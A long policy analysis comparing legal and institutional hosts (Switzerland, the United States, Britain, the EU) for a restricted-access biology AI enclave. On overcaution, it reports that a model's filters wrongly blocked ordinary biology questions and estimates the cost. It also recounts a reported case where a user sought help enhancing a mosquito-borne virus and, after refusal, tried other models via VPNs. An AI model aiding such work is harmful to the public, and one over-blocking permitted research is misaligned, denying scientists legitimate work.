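Digital Watch's *Welcome address* records that Fasel also mentioned the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which Switzerland launched to widen access to AI research and solutions. It gives participants access to the supercomputer in Lugano, and Fasel said that states from Africa, Europe and Asia already take part. The network shows that Switzerland will share scarce computing power with foreign researchers, including some from poorer countries, and a Nairobi institute might find it a useful starting point. But ICAIN is meant to broaden access and an enclave has to restrict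 it, so somebody would have to add vetting, isolated machines and checks on results.

### The Brazilian user's queries under each legal form

American prosecutors seeking six months of queries from a user in São Paulo would have to persuade a different person depending on whether the enclave was a foundation, an international organisation or a digital embassy. This assumes that the operator uses its own servers in Geneva and that the prosecutors go through official channels.

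| Operator | Who decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary foundation | A Swiss prosecutor, subject to appeal | The queries go to the United States if the treaty's conditions are met |
| Organisation with immunity | Its director or board | The organisation may refuse, or hand over what it thinks justified |
| Digital embassy under Brazilian law | Brazilian authorities | Brazil may send the queries, and can probably read them itself |

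An organisation with immunity would often want to help, since it exists to prevent users from passing on vaccine-escape mutations. It should decide beforehand what evidence it requires and who will judge that evidence. Otherwise the director will have to invent a procedure during an emergency, while the American government waits for an answer.

None of these legal forms protects copies of the logs that the developer keeps in Virginia.

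### Whether users would trust a neutral host

The case for Geneva is that scientists and governments who distrust the United States or China might accept a host in a third country. A Kenyan ministry might let its laboratories upload sequences from a new outbreak to a Swiss operator but not to an American one. A Chinese institute might make the same choice, and an American developer would not agree to an enclave in Shanghai. The list of organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations is mild evidence that such groups can work together, although endorsing a document is far easier than sharing a hazardous model.

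People often cite demands from the Global South in support of a neutral host. On 3 and 4 March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a workshop in Nairobi on AI tools for pandemic preparedness, including the platform CEPI is building. Carter and Olsen report that participants wanted decisions about which users to trust and which institutions are legitimate to depend on context and respect equitable access. The bodies overseeing those decisions should be "representative, transparent, and trusted".

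That demand is about who governs access, and moving the servers to Geneva doesn't meet it. A Swiss board of retired European diplomats would be neutral but not representative. Dividing seats by number of applicants wouldn't meet the demand either, because on a board of nine, the 40 Americans would get four seats, the 35 applicants from other Australia Group countries three, and everyone else two. The founders would probably have to give African, Asian and Latin American members more seats than their current number of users justifies.

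CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, which can conflict with attention to context. A rule that every applicant needs three papers in well-known journals is clear and objective, but it might exclude a competent public health laboratory in Kisumu that rarely publishes. One solution would be to publish the criteria and let a regional committee accept other evidence if it explains its reasons in writing.

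Not everyone considers Switzerland neutral, either. Russia has maintained since 2022 that it no longer is, because it adopted most EU sanctions over Ukraine. The eight Chinese applicants may also become sceptical, because if the model is American, a Geneva operator would probably have to turn them away, just as the company in Virginia would.

Neutrality is most useful when the model isn't American. With an American model, it mainly helps people who can get a licence and worry about their records, such as the 15 Brazilians and Kenyans. That benefit is real, but modest compared with the effort of setting up a new international organisation.

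### American technology and Swiss politics

A Swiss enclave would still depend on the United States for its model, its chips and perhaps its cloud. Even an operator with legal immunity can't run an American model if the developer withdraws it on US government orders.

The operator can reduce this dependence, though, by using Swiss academic machines instead of an American cloud. The Lugano supercomputer has American processors, but a ban on new exports wouldn't by itself stop those already installed. For general help with planning and coding, users could use Apertus, a Swiss language model whose weights, training data and recipes are all public. Apertus couldn't replace a specialist model of viral proteins, so the enclave would need a European or Asian developer to supply one. Until it finds one, it remains exposed to an order like the one of June 2026.

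Dependence on Swiss politics is a smaller worry, but a host country can change its policies. The Federal Council may limit immunity to a fixed period and may revoke it if the organisation abuses it. Voters can also change policy. The FDFA announced a national vote for 27 September 2026 on the Neutrality Initiative, which would write a stricter form of neutrality into the constitution and largely confine Swiss sanctions to those of the United Nations. The government wanted to keep its existing practice. A strict rule would make Switzerland more acceptable to Russia and perhaps less acceptable to the United States, and an enclave has little influence over either government.

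Switzerland may also lose access to European AI initiatives. Swissinfo reported an expert's fear that the EU would exclude the country from them, as it already excludes non-members from some cybersecurity work. French and German agencies might then prefer to fund an enclave inside the EU.

Switzerland has strong reasons to support international bodies. Dodis' *International Geneva* describes a support package of 269 million francs, which the government approved because those bodies were short of money and other states were competing to host them. For 2026, the Swiss Federal Administration made "digital host state" one of its priorities and promised better data centre security and cloud infrastructure for Geneva's organisations. An enclave could benefit from both. It should still ask for a long notice period in its agreement, so that if policy changes, it has time to move the records before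 the protection ends.

### Overseeing an operator that the police can't search

The immunity that protects the virologist from prying governments can also protect a careless operator. Suppose staff stop checking results properly, or admit users as favours to governments on the board. An ordinary foundation has a Swiss supervisor, can be sued, and has to let in the police if they suspect a crime. An organisation with full immunity could refuse all of that. Switzerland could withdraw the immunity afterwards, but a list of dangerous mutations might already have left the enclave.

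The most serious argument against full immunity for an enclave seems to be that its main risk is a user taking the results home and making a weapon. CERN doesn't run a service with that as its main risk.

The founders could ask for only some of the privileges, since the Swiss Federal Council decides the scope of immunity case by case and allows partial agreements. An agreement could make the operator's archives inviolable, including users' identity files, queries and unpublished data, while leaving the building and staff under ordinary Swiss law. It could also give named outside inspectors the right to see everything, including the archives, and oblige the board to waive immunity when they report evidence of weapons work. Users would then have to trust the inspectors, but if several countries appointed them, no single government could use an inspection to collect names.

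The Host State Act requires the government to make sure that an organisation with legal immunity has a satisfactory way to settle private disputes, usually arbitration. Without one, a scientist who believes that a staff member leaked her vaccine data to a competitor would have nowhere to bring a claim.

### Persuading developers to send their weights

Developers may refuse to send their weights to an enclave. They can vet users themselves and keep the weights under their own control, as OpenAI does. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses, and directs those that need the most capable biological model to a separate programme. If OpenAI sent the weights to an operator with immunity and someone there copied them, it might be unable to sue.

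Encryption partly addresses this problem. *Beyond Pre-Training* treats hosting private models as a basic requirement of the Swiss supercomputing centre's service, in which customers hold their own keys. An enclave could extend this idea by giving the developer the keys to the weights and the operator the keys to the user records. The centre's staff then couldn't read either from the disks. An American court could still stop the model by ordering the developer to withhold its key, but that key wouldn't decrypt the virologist's file.

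The weights would still be exposed while the model runs, so the developer would want confidential computing, its own security audit and a contract that lets it withdraw the model. Each would give the developer, an American company, more power over a supposedly neutral enclave. The operator could refuse the most intrusive terms, but then it might have no model to offer.

Academic laboratories are probably easier to persuade than companies. Many would otherwise publish their weights for anyone to download, so an enclave in Geneva would give them more control over their models than they usually have. The most likely first supplier may be a university group in Europe or Asia that has built a model too hazardous to publish and has no staff to vet users from 20 countries.

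## Hosting in the United States or another developer's home state

A company that can vet its own users has good reasons to keep its model in its home country, which for the hypothetical company means an enclave in Virginia. A university group with no staff to vet users might gladly send its weights to Geneva instead.

### What a home host offers, and what it is worth to a foreign user

If the model stays in Virginia, the company doesn't have to export the weights, and no second government can seize them. The virologist in Nairobi benefits too, because her results won't need a Swiss licence on top of any American one. Foreign staff who handle the weights may still need licences even in Virginia, so the advantage is greatest for a company that employs mostly Americans.

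A developer that runs its own model can also fix it quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August cut these false blocks by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times. If 100 users each ran ten queries a day and a filter wrongly blocked 2% of them, such an update would reduce wrong refusals from 20 a day to three. A Geneva operator could report the same fault but would have to wait for the developer to send a new version, which might count as another export.

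Developers may also notice misuse that a single enclave would miss. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists who had used its models for potentially dangerous biology. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user with ties to a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for a project that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. When the model refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Anthropic could connect the attempts because it runs all of those models. An independent operator in Geneva would have seen only what the user did inside the enclave.

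The virologist may find this less reassuring. Like the military researcher, she studies how a mosquito-borne virus evades immunity, so an automated filter might not distinguish her queries from his. Anthropic stresses that intent is hard to judge. It didn't name the scientists publicly, but it shared its findings with government authorities. If a developer monitors the enclave, the virologist needs a reviewer who knows her field and a way to contest a mistaken flag before someone writes a report about her.

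Police in the home state can obtain the operator's records without a treaty request, so American prosecutors could learn within days what the Brazilian suspect in São Paulo had received. But they would need the Brazilian police to arrest him, wherever the servers were. A home host is therefore most useful against suspects who live in the home country, and nearly all of the enclave's foreign users live elsewhere. Those users also have the most reason to worry about how easily American agencies can read their files.

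The remaining attractions are public money and computing power. Google DeepMind is already giving selected scientists, including some at US national laboratories, access to its newer research agents, according to AI News. One of the laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, plans to use AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's protein structure model, to design antibodies that work against a whole family of viruses. Staff at an enclave there would have expert colleagues and existing links with a developer.

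A government that pays for an enclave may want to give its own scientists priority. Suppose an enclave in the United States has 100 users, 40 of them American. If a pandemic left room for only 60 users and the Americans had priority, the 60 foreigners would compete for 20 places. A foreign institute should ask for a guaranteed share of places before it depends on the enclave.

### National laboratories in the United States

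Some American biologists doubt that current tools need an enclave. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, concludes that managed access is probably not the right control for today's biological design tools (AI models that predict or design molecules such as proteins).

His main complaint is that nobody has clearly defined the threats. Without a clear definition, he argues, it's unclear which tools need restrictions, who should manage them and who should have access. He also worries about cost, since academic groups build many of these tools and few could afford to run servers for outside users, maintain them for years and vet every applicant.

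Restrictions also make a model less useful. Scientists who can only send queries can't retrain the model on their own data or build it into other software, and their colleagues can't examine it properly. Rivera cites the dispute over AlphaFold 3, whose developers published a paper in *Nature* without the code. Critics complained that even the peer reviewers hadn't seen the code, and that the public version allowed only ten submissions a day. Other researchers had already built an open copy of the previous version, which Rivera considers duplicated effort.

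These objections are stronger against an ordinary query service than against an enclave. An enclave could let users retrain the model inside, provided the new weights stayed there, and it could admit peer reviewers. A publicly funded operator would also spare the academic developer the cost. The lack of agreement on threats is a more serious problem, because someone has to decide which models belong in the enclave.

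The hypothetical model is one of the easier cases because it predicts which mutations defeat a vaccine. Rivera expects riskier design tools in the near to medium term. His paper dates from September 2025, and by August 2026 Anthropic considered Fable 5 better than experts at some highly complex biological tasks. This makes the threat assessment Rivera asks for more urgent, although a developer's claim about a general-purpose model doesn't prove that specialist design tools have become more dangerous.

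For future high-risk tools, he recommends the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have large computers and experience securing classified research. The labs would offer several levels of access, depending partly on a user's institution and purpose. Academic developers could place their models there instead of building their own system.

Rivera also admires the "passport" that the medical research programme All of Us uses for its sensitive data. A scientist's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for her conduct. She takes a course, passes an exam and agrees to a code of conduct. She then describes each new project and opens a new workspace for it, without applying for access again.

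A passport would spare the virologist much repeated vetting, although the operator would still have to check each project's export status. Its value to her depends on whether the Department of Energy would accept an institute in Nairobi as the responsible party. Rivera addresses his recommendations to US agencies and proposes no rules for foreign users. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected foreigners to have trouble at such a laboratory, and its experience with classified work could easily add to that trouble.

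### The companies' own access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic already give scientists access from the United States, on terms that differ a great deal between ordinary models and restricted biology:

| Programme | What scientists get | Who can apply | Foreign institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, special access for life sciences | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | Selected institutions with a service agreement | No stated rule |
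| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Access to its biology models for defensive work | Vetted developers and government partners | Includes a new British laboratory |
| Anthropic, team plan for scientists | Ordinary Claude subscriptions, free or at a discount | Research groups at universities and non-profit institutions | Scientists around the world |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | Free credits for research projects | Researchers whose projects pass a biosecurity assessment | Partners around the world |

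OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is the closest to an enclave in purpose. OpenAI reviews an institution's biosafety, security and intended use, then allows fuller answers while still blocking help with weapons. Applicants request a form from their OpenAI account representative. A large Swiss university may have a representative, but the virologist's institute may not. In that case, the lack of a commercial contract could exclude her before anyone considers her nationality or her science.

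Anthropic is more generous with its ordinary service. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), it offered 10,000 one-year subscriptions to scientists worldwide. Applicants had to lead a research group and have their institution verified, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre 10.000 cupos gratuitos y rebajados de Claude para científicos*. But the offer didn't lift Anthropic's limits on professional biology and drug development. Biologists and chemists still had to use its less restricted Opus models for some tasks.

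The same caution applies to research credits. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partners from around the world, but every application goes through a biosecurity assessment. Anthropic can also disqualify an application at its sole discretion if it suspects bad faith or has concerns about compliance with the programme's rules. In September the company began giving vetted professionals access to more of its restricted biology capabilities. The virologist would need this access, and her chances of getting an ordinary subscription are a poor guide to whether she would get it.

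A company can also change its terms without any government order. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service on its own authority. An enclave's contract could partly protect users through published criteria, a right of appeal and time to finish a project before access ends.

### The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced a more substantial project, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit organisation that will use leading AI models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

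The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and aims to provide access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its biology models and expertise.

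So at most a third of the announced £300 million is public money that the lab could spend on staff of its choosing. Model credits would let the lab run very many queries, but they can't be used to pay a virologist to check results before release. If the lab ever opened an enclave, its capacity to serve foreign researchers might depend more on the public money available for staff than on the companies' contributions.

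The government has settled the lab's purpose, main backers and non-profit status, but not foreign users' rights. Although the Cabinet Office promises partnerships in Britain and abroad, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the lab a "major new global institution", the announcement contains no rules on whether foreign scientists can apply, who would vet them or what records the lab would keep. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* also noted that details of the remit and operations had yet to emerge.

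The plan describes a research organisation with partners, not an enclave that outsiders can log into, so the virologist's best chance might be a joint project with a British university or public health laboratory. That could work well for one vaccine project, but it would be a poor substitute for a service that any qualified scientist could apply to use.

Britain is also the home state of only some of the developers. Basecamp is British, and DeepMind is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Their credits probably pay for models that run on the companies' own services, in which case the weights needn't come to Britain. An order like that of June 2026 could then cut off the lab's British scientists as well as its foreign partners, and leave the lab with millions of pounds of credits it couldn't use.

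*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes a British strategy of acting as an "honest broker" in AI. The biosecurity lab may find that role easier with a Kenyan institute than with a Chinese one. It belongs to a national initiative that also includes Britain's public health agency and the government's defence laboratory. Those links would help the lab respond to an outbreak or a misuse alert, but a scientist in Wuhan might wonder which partners could see her queries.

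### The European Union's proposed assurance levels

A model built in France or Germany would have its home state in the European Union, whose current plans concern control of the machines more than access for scientists. In June 2026 the European Commission presented a package of technology laws. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one aim was to make sure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

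The package includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels. According to Chavez, the lowest level is for services on infrastructure inside the EU, and the highest requires control of the whole supply chain, free from interference by non-EU countries. The two middle levels could exclude American companies because of the US government's powers over them, although the Commission would have some discretion to certify non-European providers. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and in some cases replace foreign services with European ones.

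If the hypothetical company opened an enclave in Lyon, it could probably reach the lowest level by using local servers. Handing the enclave to a French operator would improve its chances of reaching the middle levels. The highest level would be very difficult to reach with an American model, because the US government could order the developer to withdraw it or stop updating it. A French model on French-owned servers would have a better chance, though its processors would probably still be American.

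The levels would matter if a public hospital or laboratory in the EU wanted to use the enclave for sensitive work and had to choose a service at a certain level. The French clinician with 40 patient records might then be able to use the enclave in Lyon with a French model but not with an American one. The levels wouldn't affect whether a Kenyan can log in.

The Act was still a proposal when Chavez wrote in July. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text before it becomes law. That commonly takes more than a year, and they may change the levels. An operator shouldn't choose a host expecting a particular certificate.

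Chavez doubts that the Act would do much to counter American power, because a European-owned service can still depend on American suppliers. He fears that Europe could spend billions of euros for an uncertain return. This objection seems stronger for a continent's entire cloud industry than for one enclave, which needs only a moderate number of processors and a specialist model. A small European operator could remove most of its American suppliers without waiting for the Act.

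### Letting one government choose the world's researchers

The main objection to home-state hosting is political. If the model, the operator and the servers are all American, the US government can decide which of the world's scientists may use the best tool for studying vaccine escape. It could favour allies or use access as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Even if it never did either, a ministry in Nairobi might hesitate to base a vaccine programme on a service that US officials could withdraw.

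Moving an American model to Geneva removes only part of the US government's power over it, because US export rules still apply. But hosting a model in its developer's home state also gives that government direct control of the building and the user files, so foreign users have reason to ask for something in return.

Chavez thinks assurances should come from the US government. Companies can offer encryption and local management, but they can't promise to disobey an American order. Only the government can limit its own use of its powers to cut off services and obtain data, and Chavez proposes rules for both.

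For cut-offs, the government would need a specific reason, such as sanctions evasion, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. It would normally:

- give notice, name the law it was using and allow time to fix the problem
- try lesser measures before a complete cut-off, such as slowing the service or supervising its handover
- keep AI systems running if essential services such as health care depend on them
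- justify the breadth of any order against a whole model, and choose the narrowest form that deals with the danger

A faster procedure would cover narrowly defined emergencies. In an enclave, the narrowest measure would often be to suspend one user's access or work on one pathogen. Officials could stop a suspicious Rift Valley fever project without interrupting a measles researcher in Paris.

The rules on data would protect foreign government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure or essential services. American investigators would normally ask such a customer for its data directly, or go through its government, and give it a chance to object. Chavez treats secret intelligence collection separately, because notifying the target would defeat its purpose. He wants Congress to write into law the limits on such collection in Executive Order 14086. The order restricts surveillance to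 what is necessary and proportionate, and it set up a court to review complaints.

These rules would have helped many of Anthropic's foreign customers in June, but they would do less for the virologist. Chavez would limit them to allies and trusted partners that accept security commitments in return, and to systems whose interruption would have public consequences. Most of the 35 applicants from other Australia Group countries would meet the first condition. Kenya and Brazil might meet it, and China wouldn't. Under the second condition, the enclave might count as an essential service during an outbreak but probably not in an ordinary year.

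An enclave would therefore need a broader promise that covered vetted users by name or institution, whatever their country's relationship with Washington. After the June order, leaders of the Group of Seven reportedly discussed restoring access for vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later asked for something similar. Extending such access to a Kenyan institute would take a further political decision.

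### Why a promise needs to become law

Chavez would first test the commitments in the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected exports of American AI. Each deal would bind the government and the companies. If the terms worked, Congress could later write them into law for American providers generally.

He insists on that last step because the government's powers have a stronger legal basis than its promises. The power to cut off a foreign user or demand data comes mostly from statutes, which only Congress can repeal. If the promise to use that power sparingly exists only in a programme or an executive order, a new administration can cancel the promise on its first day and keep the power.

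In 2023 President Biden ordered leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, then introduced a voluntary version of such reviews in June 2026. The EU's data transfer arrangement with the United States depends on Executive Order 14086, which a president could revoke just as quickly.

A promise that isn't legally binding can still have some value. The Trump administration has assured the United Arab Emirates of continued access to American chips as long as it meets security conditions, and officials called the commitment "ironclad". Breaking it without a good reason would make other governments less willing to trust the next American promise. But the Emirates is a large customer with influence in Washington, and a small enclave that serves scientists in Nairobi and São Paulo would have much less bargaining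 power.

The United States has sometimes backed a promise by giving up the means to break it. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. It's hard to do the same for an American model. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop serving them, and a developer could likewise store a spare copy of its weights abroad. But the June order also covered transfers within foreign countries, so switching on the spare copy could itself require a licence.

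A statute wouldn't be permanent either, but repealing it would take a public vote in both houses of Congress, which would usually give an enclave time to warn its users. Chavez notes that legal safeguards may be weak if a president can dismiss the officials who apply them, so the statute would also have to protect those officials from dismissal.

US rules allow the government to revoke an export licence, in whole or in part, without notice. For the virologist, the most useful protection might be a modest legal change that guarantees existing licences until the end of a project, except where there is evidence of misuse or a serious breach. She could then plan a vaccine study of several years around a model in Virginia.

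## Comparing the hosts and making the choice

The hypothetical company has to decide where to put its enclave. It can run everything in Virginia, or keep control and move only the servers to Geneva. It can also hand the model to another operator: a Swiss foundation, an organisation in Geneva with immunity, or a public laboratory in Britain.

The table compares these five set-ups under the same assumptions as the earlier counts, that the model is American and its results are controlled technology for a listed virus. An "individual licence" covers a particular user or institute. In Geneva, the operator also needs a Swiss general licence before most users abroad can receive results. A question mark means the entry is uncertain.

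| Set-up | Admitted without an individual licence | Who can stop access | Who can obtain user records | Data that cannot enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US operator in the US | 75 | US | US | EU patient records, unless the operator joins the EU-US framework or signs contractual clauses |
| US operator, servers in Geneva | Up to 75 | US and Switzerland | US and Switzerland | The same records, if staff in Virginia can open them (?) |
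| Swiss foundation | Up to 75 | Switzerland; the US through the model | Switzerland, also on another country's request; the US for any copies the developer holds | Nothing beyond the limits common to all five |
| Organisation with immunity | Up to 75 | The US through the model; Switzerland by withdrawing privileges | Nobody without its consent; the US for the developer's copies | EU patient records (?) |
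| UK public laboratory | Applicants in Britain (?); others unknown | UK; the US through the model | UK; the US directly (?) | Unknown |

"Up to 75" allows for applicants from countries such as India, which belongs to the Australia Group but may not be on the Swiss list. Immunity raises a doubt about patient records because the EU approves transfers to Switzerland based on Swiss law, and that approval may not cover an organisation that is immune from Swiss courts.

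The records column leaves out intelligence collection and orders to the users themselves.

Outbreak data that Chinese officials refuse to release can't enter an enclave in any of the five hosts. The American limits on showing genomes to users in China rarely matter here, because the eight Chinese applicants are unlikely to get in if the enclave uses an American model.

Moving only the servers to Switzerland is the easiest option to reject, because it lets in no additional researchers and subjects the enclave to Swiss legal powers and licensing requirements as well as American ones.

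### Pass-or-fail tests before scores

A committee choosing among the other four might mark each out of ten on several criteria and add up the weighted marks. For example, it might give a weight of 40% to admitting users, 40% to keeping their records confidential and 20% to the developer's willingness to supply the model.

The organisation with immunity scores 7 for admissions, 9 for confidentiality and 0 for the developer's consent, because the developer has refused to send its model weights. The company in Virginia scores 7, 2 and 10 on the same criteria. The organisation has the higher weighted total, 6.4 against 5.6, so the committee has chosen it, although its enclave would have no model.

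Changing the weights doesn't really solve this, because adding marks still lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another, and no amount of confidentiality can make up for a missing model. If the other two criteria kept equal weights, consent would need a weight of about 26% for Virginia to come out ahead, and nobody could have known that figure in advance.

The European Commission faced a similar problem when it bought cloud services for EU institutions. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* sets out eight objectives, such as control of data and protection from foreign law, and rates each offer from level 0 to level 4 on each one. An offer's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. In this purchase, offers had to reach at least level 2 overall, and the Commission used a weighted score only to rank those that did.

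A minimum can allow American technology. In April, the European Commission (2026) concluded from the purchase that even non-European technology could meet its minimum if providers operated it within a strict framework. It also found that level 4, which allows no critical dependence on non-EU suppliers, wasn't a useful standard yet because Europe still depends on foreign chips. If an enclave's tests for hosts included "no American parts", probably no host would pass.

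The Commission also checked the bidders' subcontractors and suppliers, and asked 19 of its 43 questions about every technical layer. An enclave operator should do the same, because a Swiss foundation might protect its records carefully and still store them in readable form on an American cloud.

For the hypothetical enclave, four tests seem essential:

| Test | US operator in the US | Swiss foundation | Organisation with immunity | UK public laboratory |
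|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the developer supply the model? | Yes | If it agrees | Doubtful | If it agrees |
| Can the Brazilians and Kenyans get results lawfully? | With a US licence | With US and Swiss licences | With US and Swiss licences | Unknown |
| Do demands for records reach the operator and not just a supplier? | Yes, on its own machines | Yes, on its own machines | Yes, on its own machines | Unknown |
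| Can outsiders inspect the operator? | Yes | Yes | Only if its agreement says so | Probably |

The British laboratory fails for now, since the government hasn't said whether foreigners may apply. The organisation with immunity fails too, because nobody has founded it and the developer would probably keep its weights. Both could pass in a few years.

That leaves Virginia and the Swiss foundation. Each could eventually admit 90 of the 100 applicants if the licences were granted. An enclave in Virginia would need fewer licences, wouldn't require exporting the weights, and would get faster repairs to the model. The foundation would protect queries and unpublished sequences better. On these facts, the company should open in Virginia.

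Before committing, though, it should ask the 50 foreigners among the 90 applicants whether they would use an enclave in Virginia, since some may refuse to leave their records with an American company. If only five would refuse, Virginia is probably still the better choice. If 25 would, the enclave would serve 65 people in Virginia and up to 90 in Geneva, which would justify the extra paperwork.

### Three facts that change the ranking

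**If the model comes from outside the United States**, the Swiss foundation ranks first. The 15 Brazilians and Kenyans would need only a Swiss licence, and the eight Chinese applicants and the Iranian in Lausanne would have some chance of admission. The US government could still put pressure on the foundation's suppliers, but it could no longer order the developer to withdraw the model. Hosting a Swiss model in Virginia would lose this advantage.

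The foundation still has to find such a model, and a much weaker one might not be worth the move. A vaccine designer who gets poor predictions about antibody escape may waste months in the laboratory.

**If most users come from outside the Australia Group**, the choice of model matters more than the choice of host. Suppose the 100 applicants were 10 Americans, 15 people from other Australia Group countries, 65 Brazilians and Kenyans, 8 Chinese and 2 Iranians. With the American model, only 25 could start without an individual licence. The Brazilians and Kenyans would need up to 65 licences in Virginia or up to 130 in Geneva, though officials could reduce the number by letting one licence cover several people.

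Virginia's lead over Geneva therefore grows, even though the enclave mainly serves the Global South. But if BIS turned down most of the 65, neither host would work, and the founders would do better to look for a model from another country.

If confidentiality matters more than enforcement, the foundation ranks above Virginia, even with the American model. The organisation with immunity would rank higher still if it ever passed the tests. If enforcement matters more, the organisation with immunity ranks last and Virginia first, since American prosecutors could get the São Paulo suspect's file within days.

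Even then, the foundation protects only the queries, unpublished sequences and results of the 15 Brazilians and Kenyans. It can't hide the information in their licence applications, which the US government already has.

| Facts | Best choice | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| American model, 75 applicants from Australia Group countries | US operator in the US | Swiss foundation |
| The same applicants, Swiss model | Swiss foundation | UK laboratory, if it admits foreigners |
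| American model, 75 applicants from other countries | US operator in the US | Swiss foundation |
| American model, confidentiality above enforcement | Swiss foundation | US operator in the US |

The table leaves out the organisation with immunity until somebody founds one.

### What to settle before opening

The operator needs the developer's written consent, covering who may use the model, who may repair it, and what happens if the operator changes its legal form or location. It should also show the plan to the developer's government and ask for a formal classification of the results. The support of one sympathetic official isn't enough, because other agencies may shape the rules. When BIS (2026) announced its November rule on remote access to chips, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

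That rule did remove one obstacle to sending weights abroad. It formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Since 19 November, an exporter of a very large model no longer has to rely on the department's promise not to enforce that control, but the controls on biological technology still apply.

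#### Licences for named groups

The company should apply for licences for the 15 Brazilians and Kenyans before it opens, if possible through one multi-year licence that lists them and their institutes. Officials have worked from lists before. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter that partly restored Mythos 5 exempted named partners and their foreign employees.

The operator should also ask for time to wind down if the government revokes a licence, since a scientist halfway through a set of scores might need only two more weeks. Chavez gives two precedents. The US government let American users of Kaspersky's security software keep receiving updates for a while after it banned the product, and it licensed Huawei to keep existing networks running. The operator can cite these decisions but can't count on the same treatment, because both were at officials' discretion.

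#### Notice of legal demands

The contract should require the operator and its suppliers to tell a user about any demand for her records unless the law forbids it, and to tell her later if a secrecy order ends. A promise of compensation gives such a term some force. Microsoft, for example, promises to compensate its European public sector and business customers if it discloses their data in breach of EU law.

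Publishing the number of demands is harder for a small enclave than for a cloud company. US law allows companies to disclose national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay. Reporting even an ordinary police demand is awkward, because if an operator with 90 users reports one demand, each user learns that a colleague may be under investigation. The operator could publish totals every few years instead.

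Suppliers may also ask for information. According to WilmerHale, the November rule requires a chip exporter to presume a violation if a foreign data centre can't supply enough information to show that it complies. A data centre in Geneva may therefore ask the enclave which users work for Chinese institutions. The enclave's operator should agree beforehand to provide totals, such as the share of computing time those institutions use, rather than names.

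#### A second supplier

At least one backup model should come from outside the United States, because a backup from another American company may become unavailable at the same time as the main model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in June 2026, while the controls on Anthropic's models were in force, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners.

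The same goes for email, cloud services and banking, since the cases of the International Criminal Court and MBaer showed how quickly American sanctions powers can cut an institution off. The November rule also affects where to put a backup site, because it requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A site in São Paulo might therefore have to use older processors, which would probably be enough for a specialist protein model.

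Microsoft's European pledge of April 2025 is a useful example of a continuity term. The company promised to keep backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. It also promised to fight any suspension order in court. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported that the promise to go to court was now binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, but didn't say whether the Swiss copy was in place.

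An enclave could ask for a similar arrangement, in which a custodian holds an encrypted copy of the weights and the enclave has the right to run it in defined circumstances. This would protect users well if the developer went bankrupt or lost interest, but much less well against a US order, because running the copy might need a licence. The contract should specify which of these events releases the copy, so that the parties don't argue about it during an emergency.

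#### Closure

Before the operator holds any weights or records, it should decide who will keep them. When the enclave closes, the developer could destroy its key to the weights and have an auditor confirm that no readable copy remains. Giving the model to another institute instead might require a new export licence.

Different user records need different arrangements. The operator has to keep export papers for five years, so it needs a custodian and enough money to pay one. It should return unpublished sequences to the scientists who supplied them, and delete old queries unless an investigator or a court has asked it to preserve them. An organisation with immunity has to finish all this before its protection ends.

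The World Economic Forum recommends that customers of digital embassies require documented plans for moving their data and work elsewhere. An enclave's plan should name the person who starts the move and the date by which users must collect their results.

#### Appeals

Carter and Butchello ask for admission criteria that are "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied". An appeal is one of the few ways an outsider can find out whether an operator applies its criteria consistently.

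The operator should publish how to appeal, who decides and how long it takes. The appeal panel should include scientists from the regions the enclave serves and exclude anyone who made the original decision. It can overturn a judgement that the virologist's project is weak. It can't waive the need for a licence, but it can check that the operator applied the right law. For instance, an Iranian with a US green card should win her appeal if the operator refused her because of her passport.

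### Rehearsing a sudden bar on one nationality

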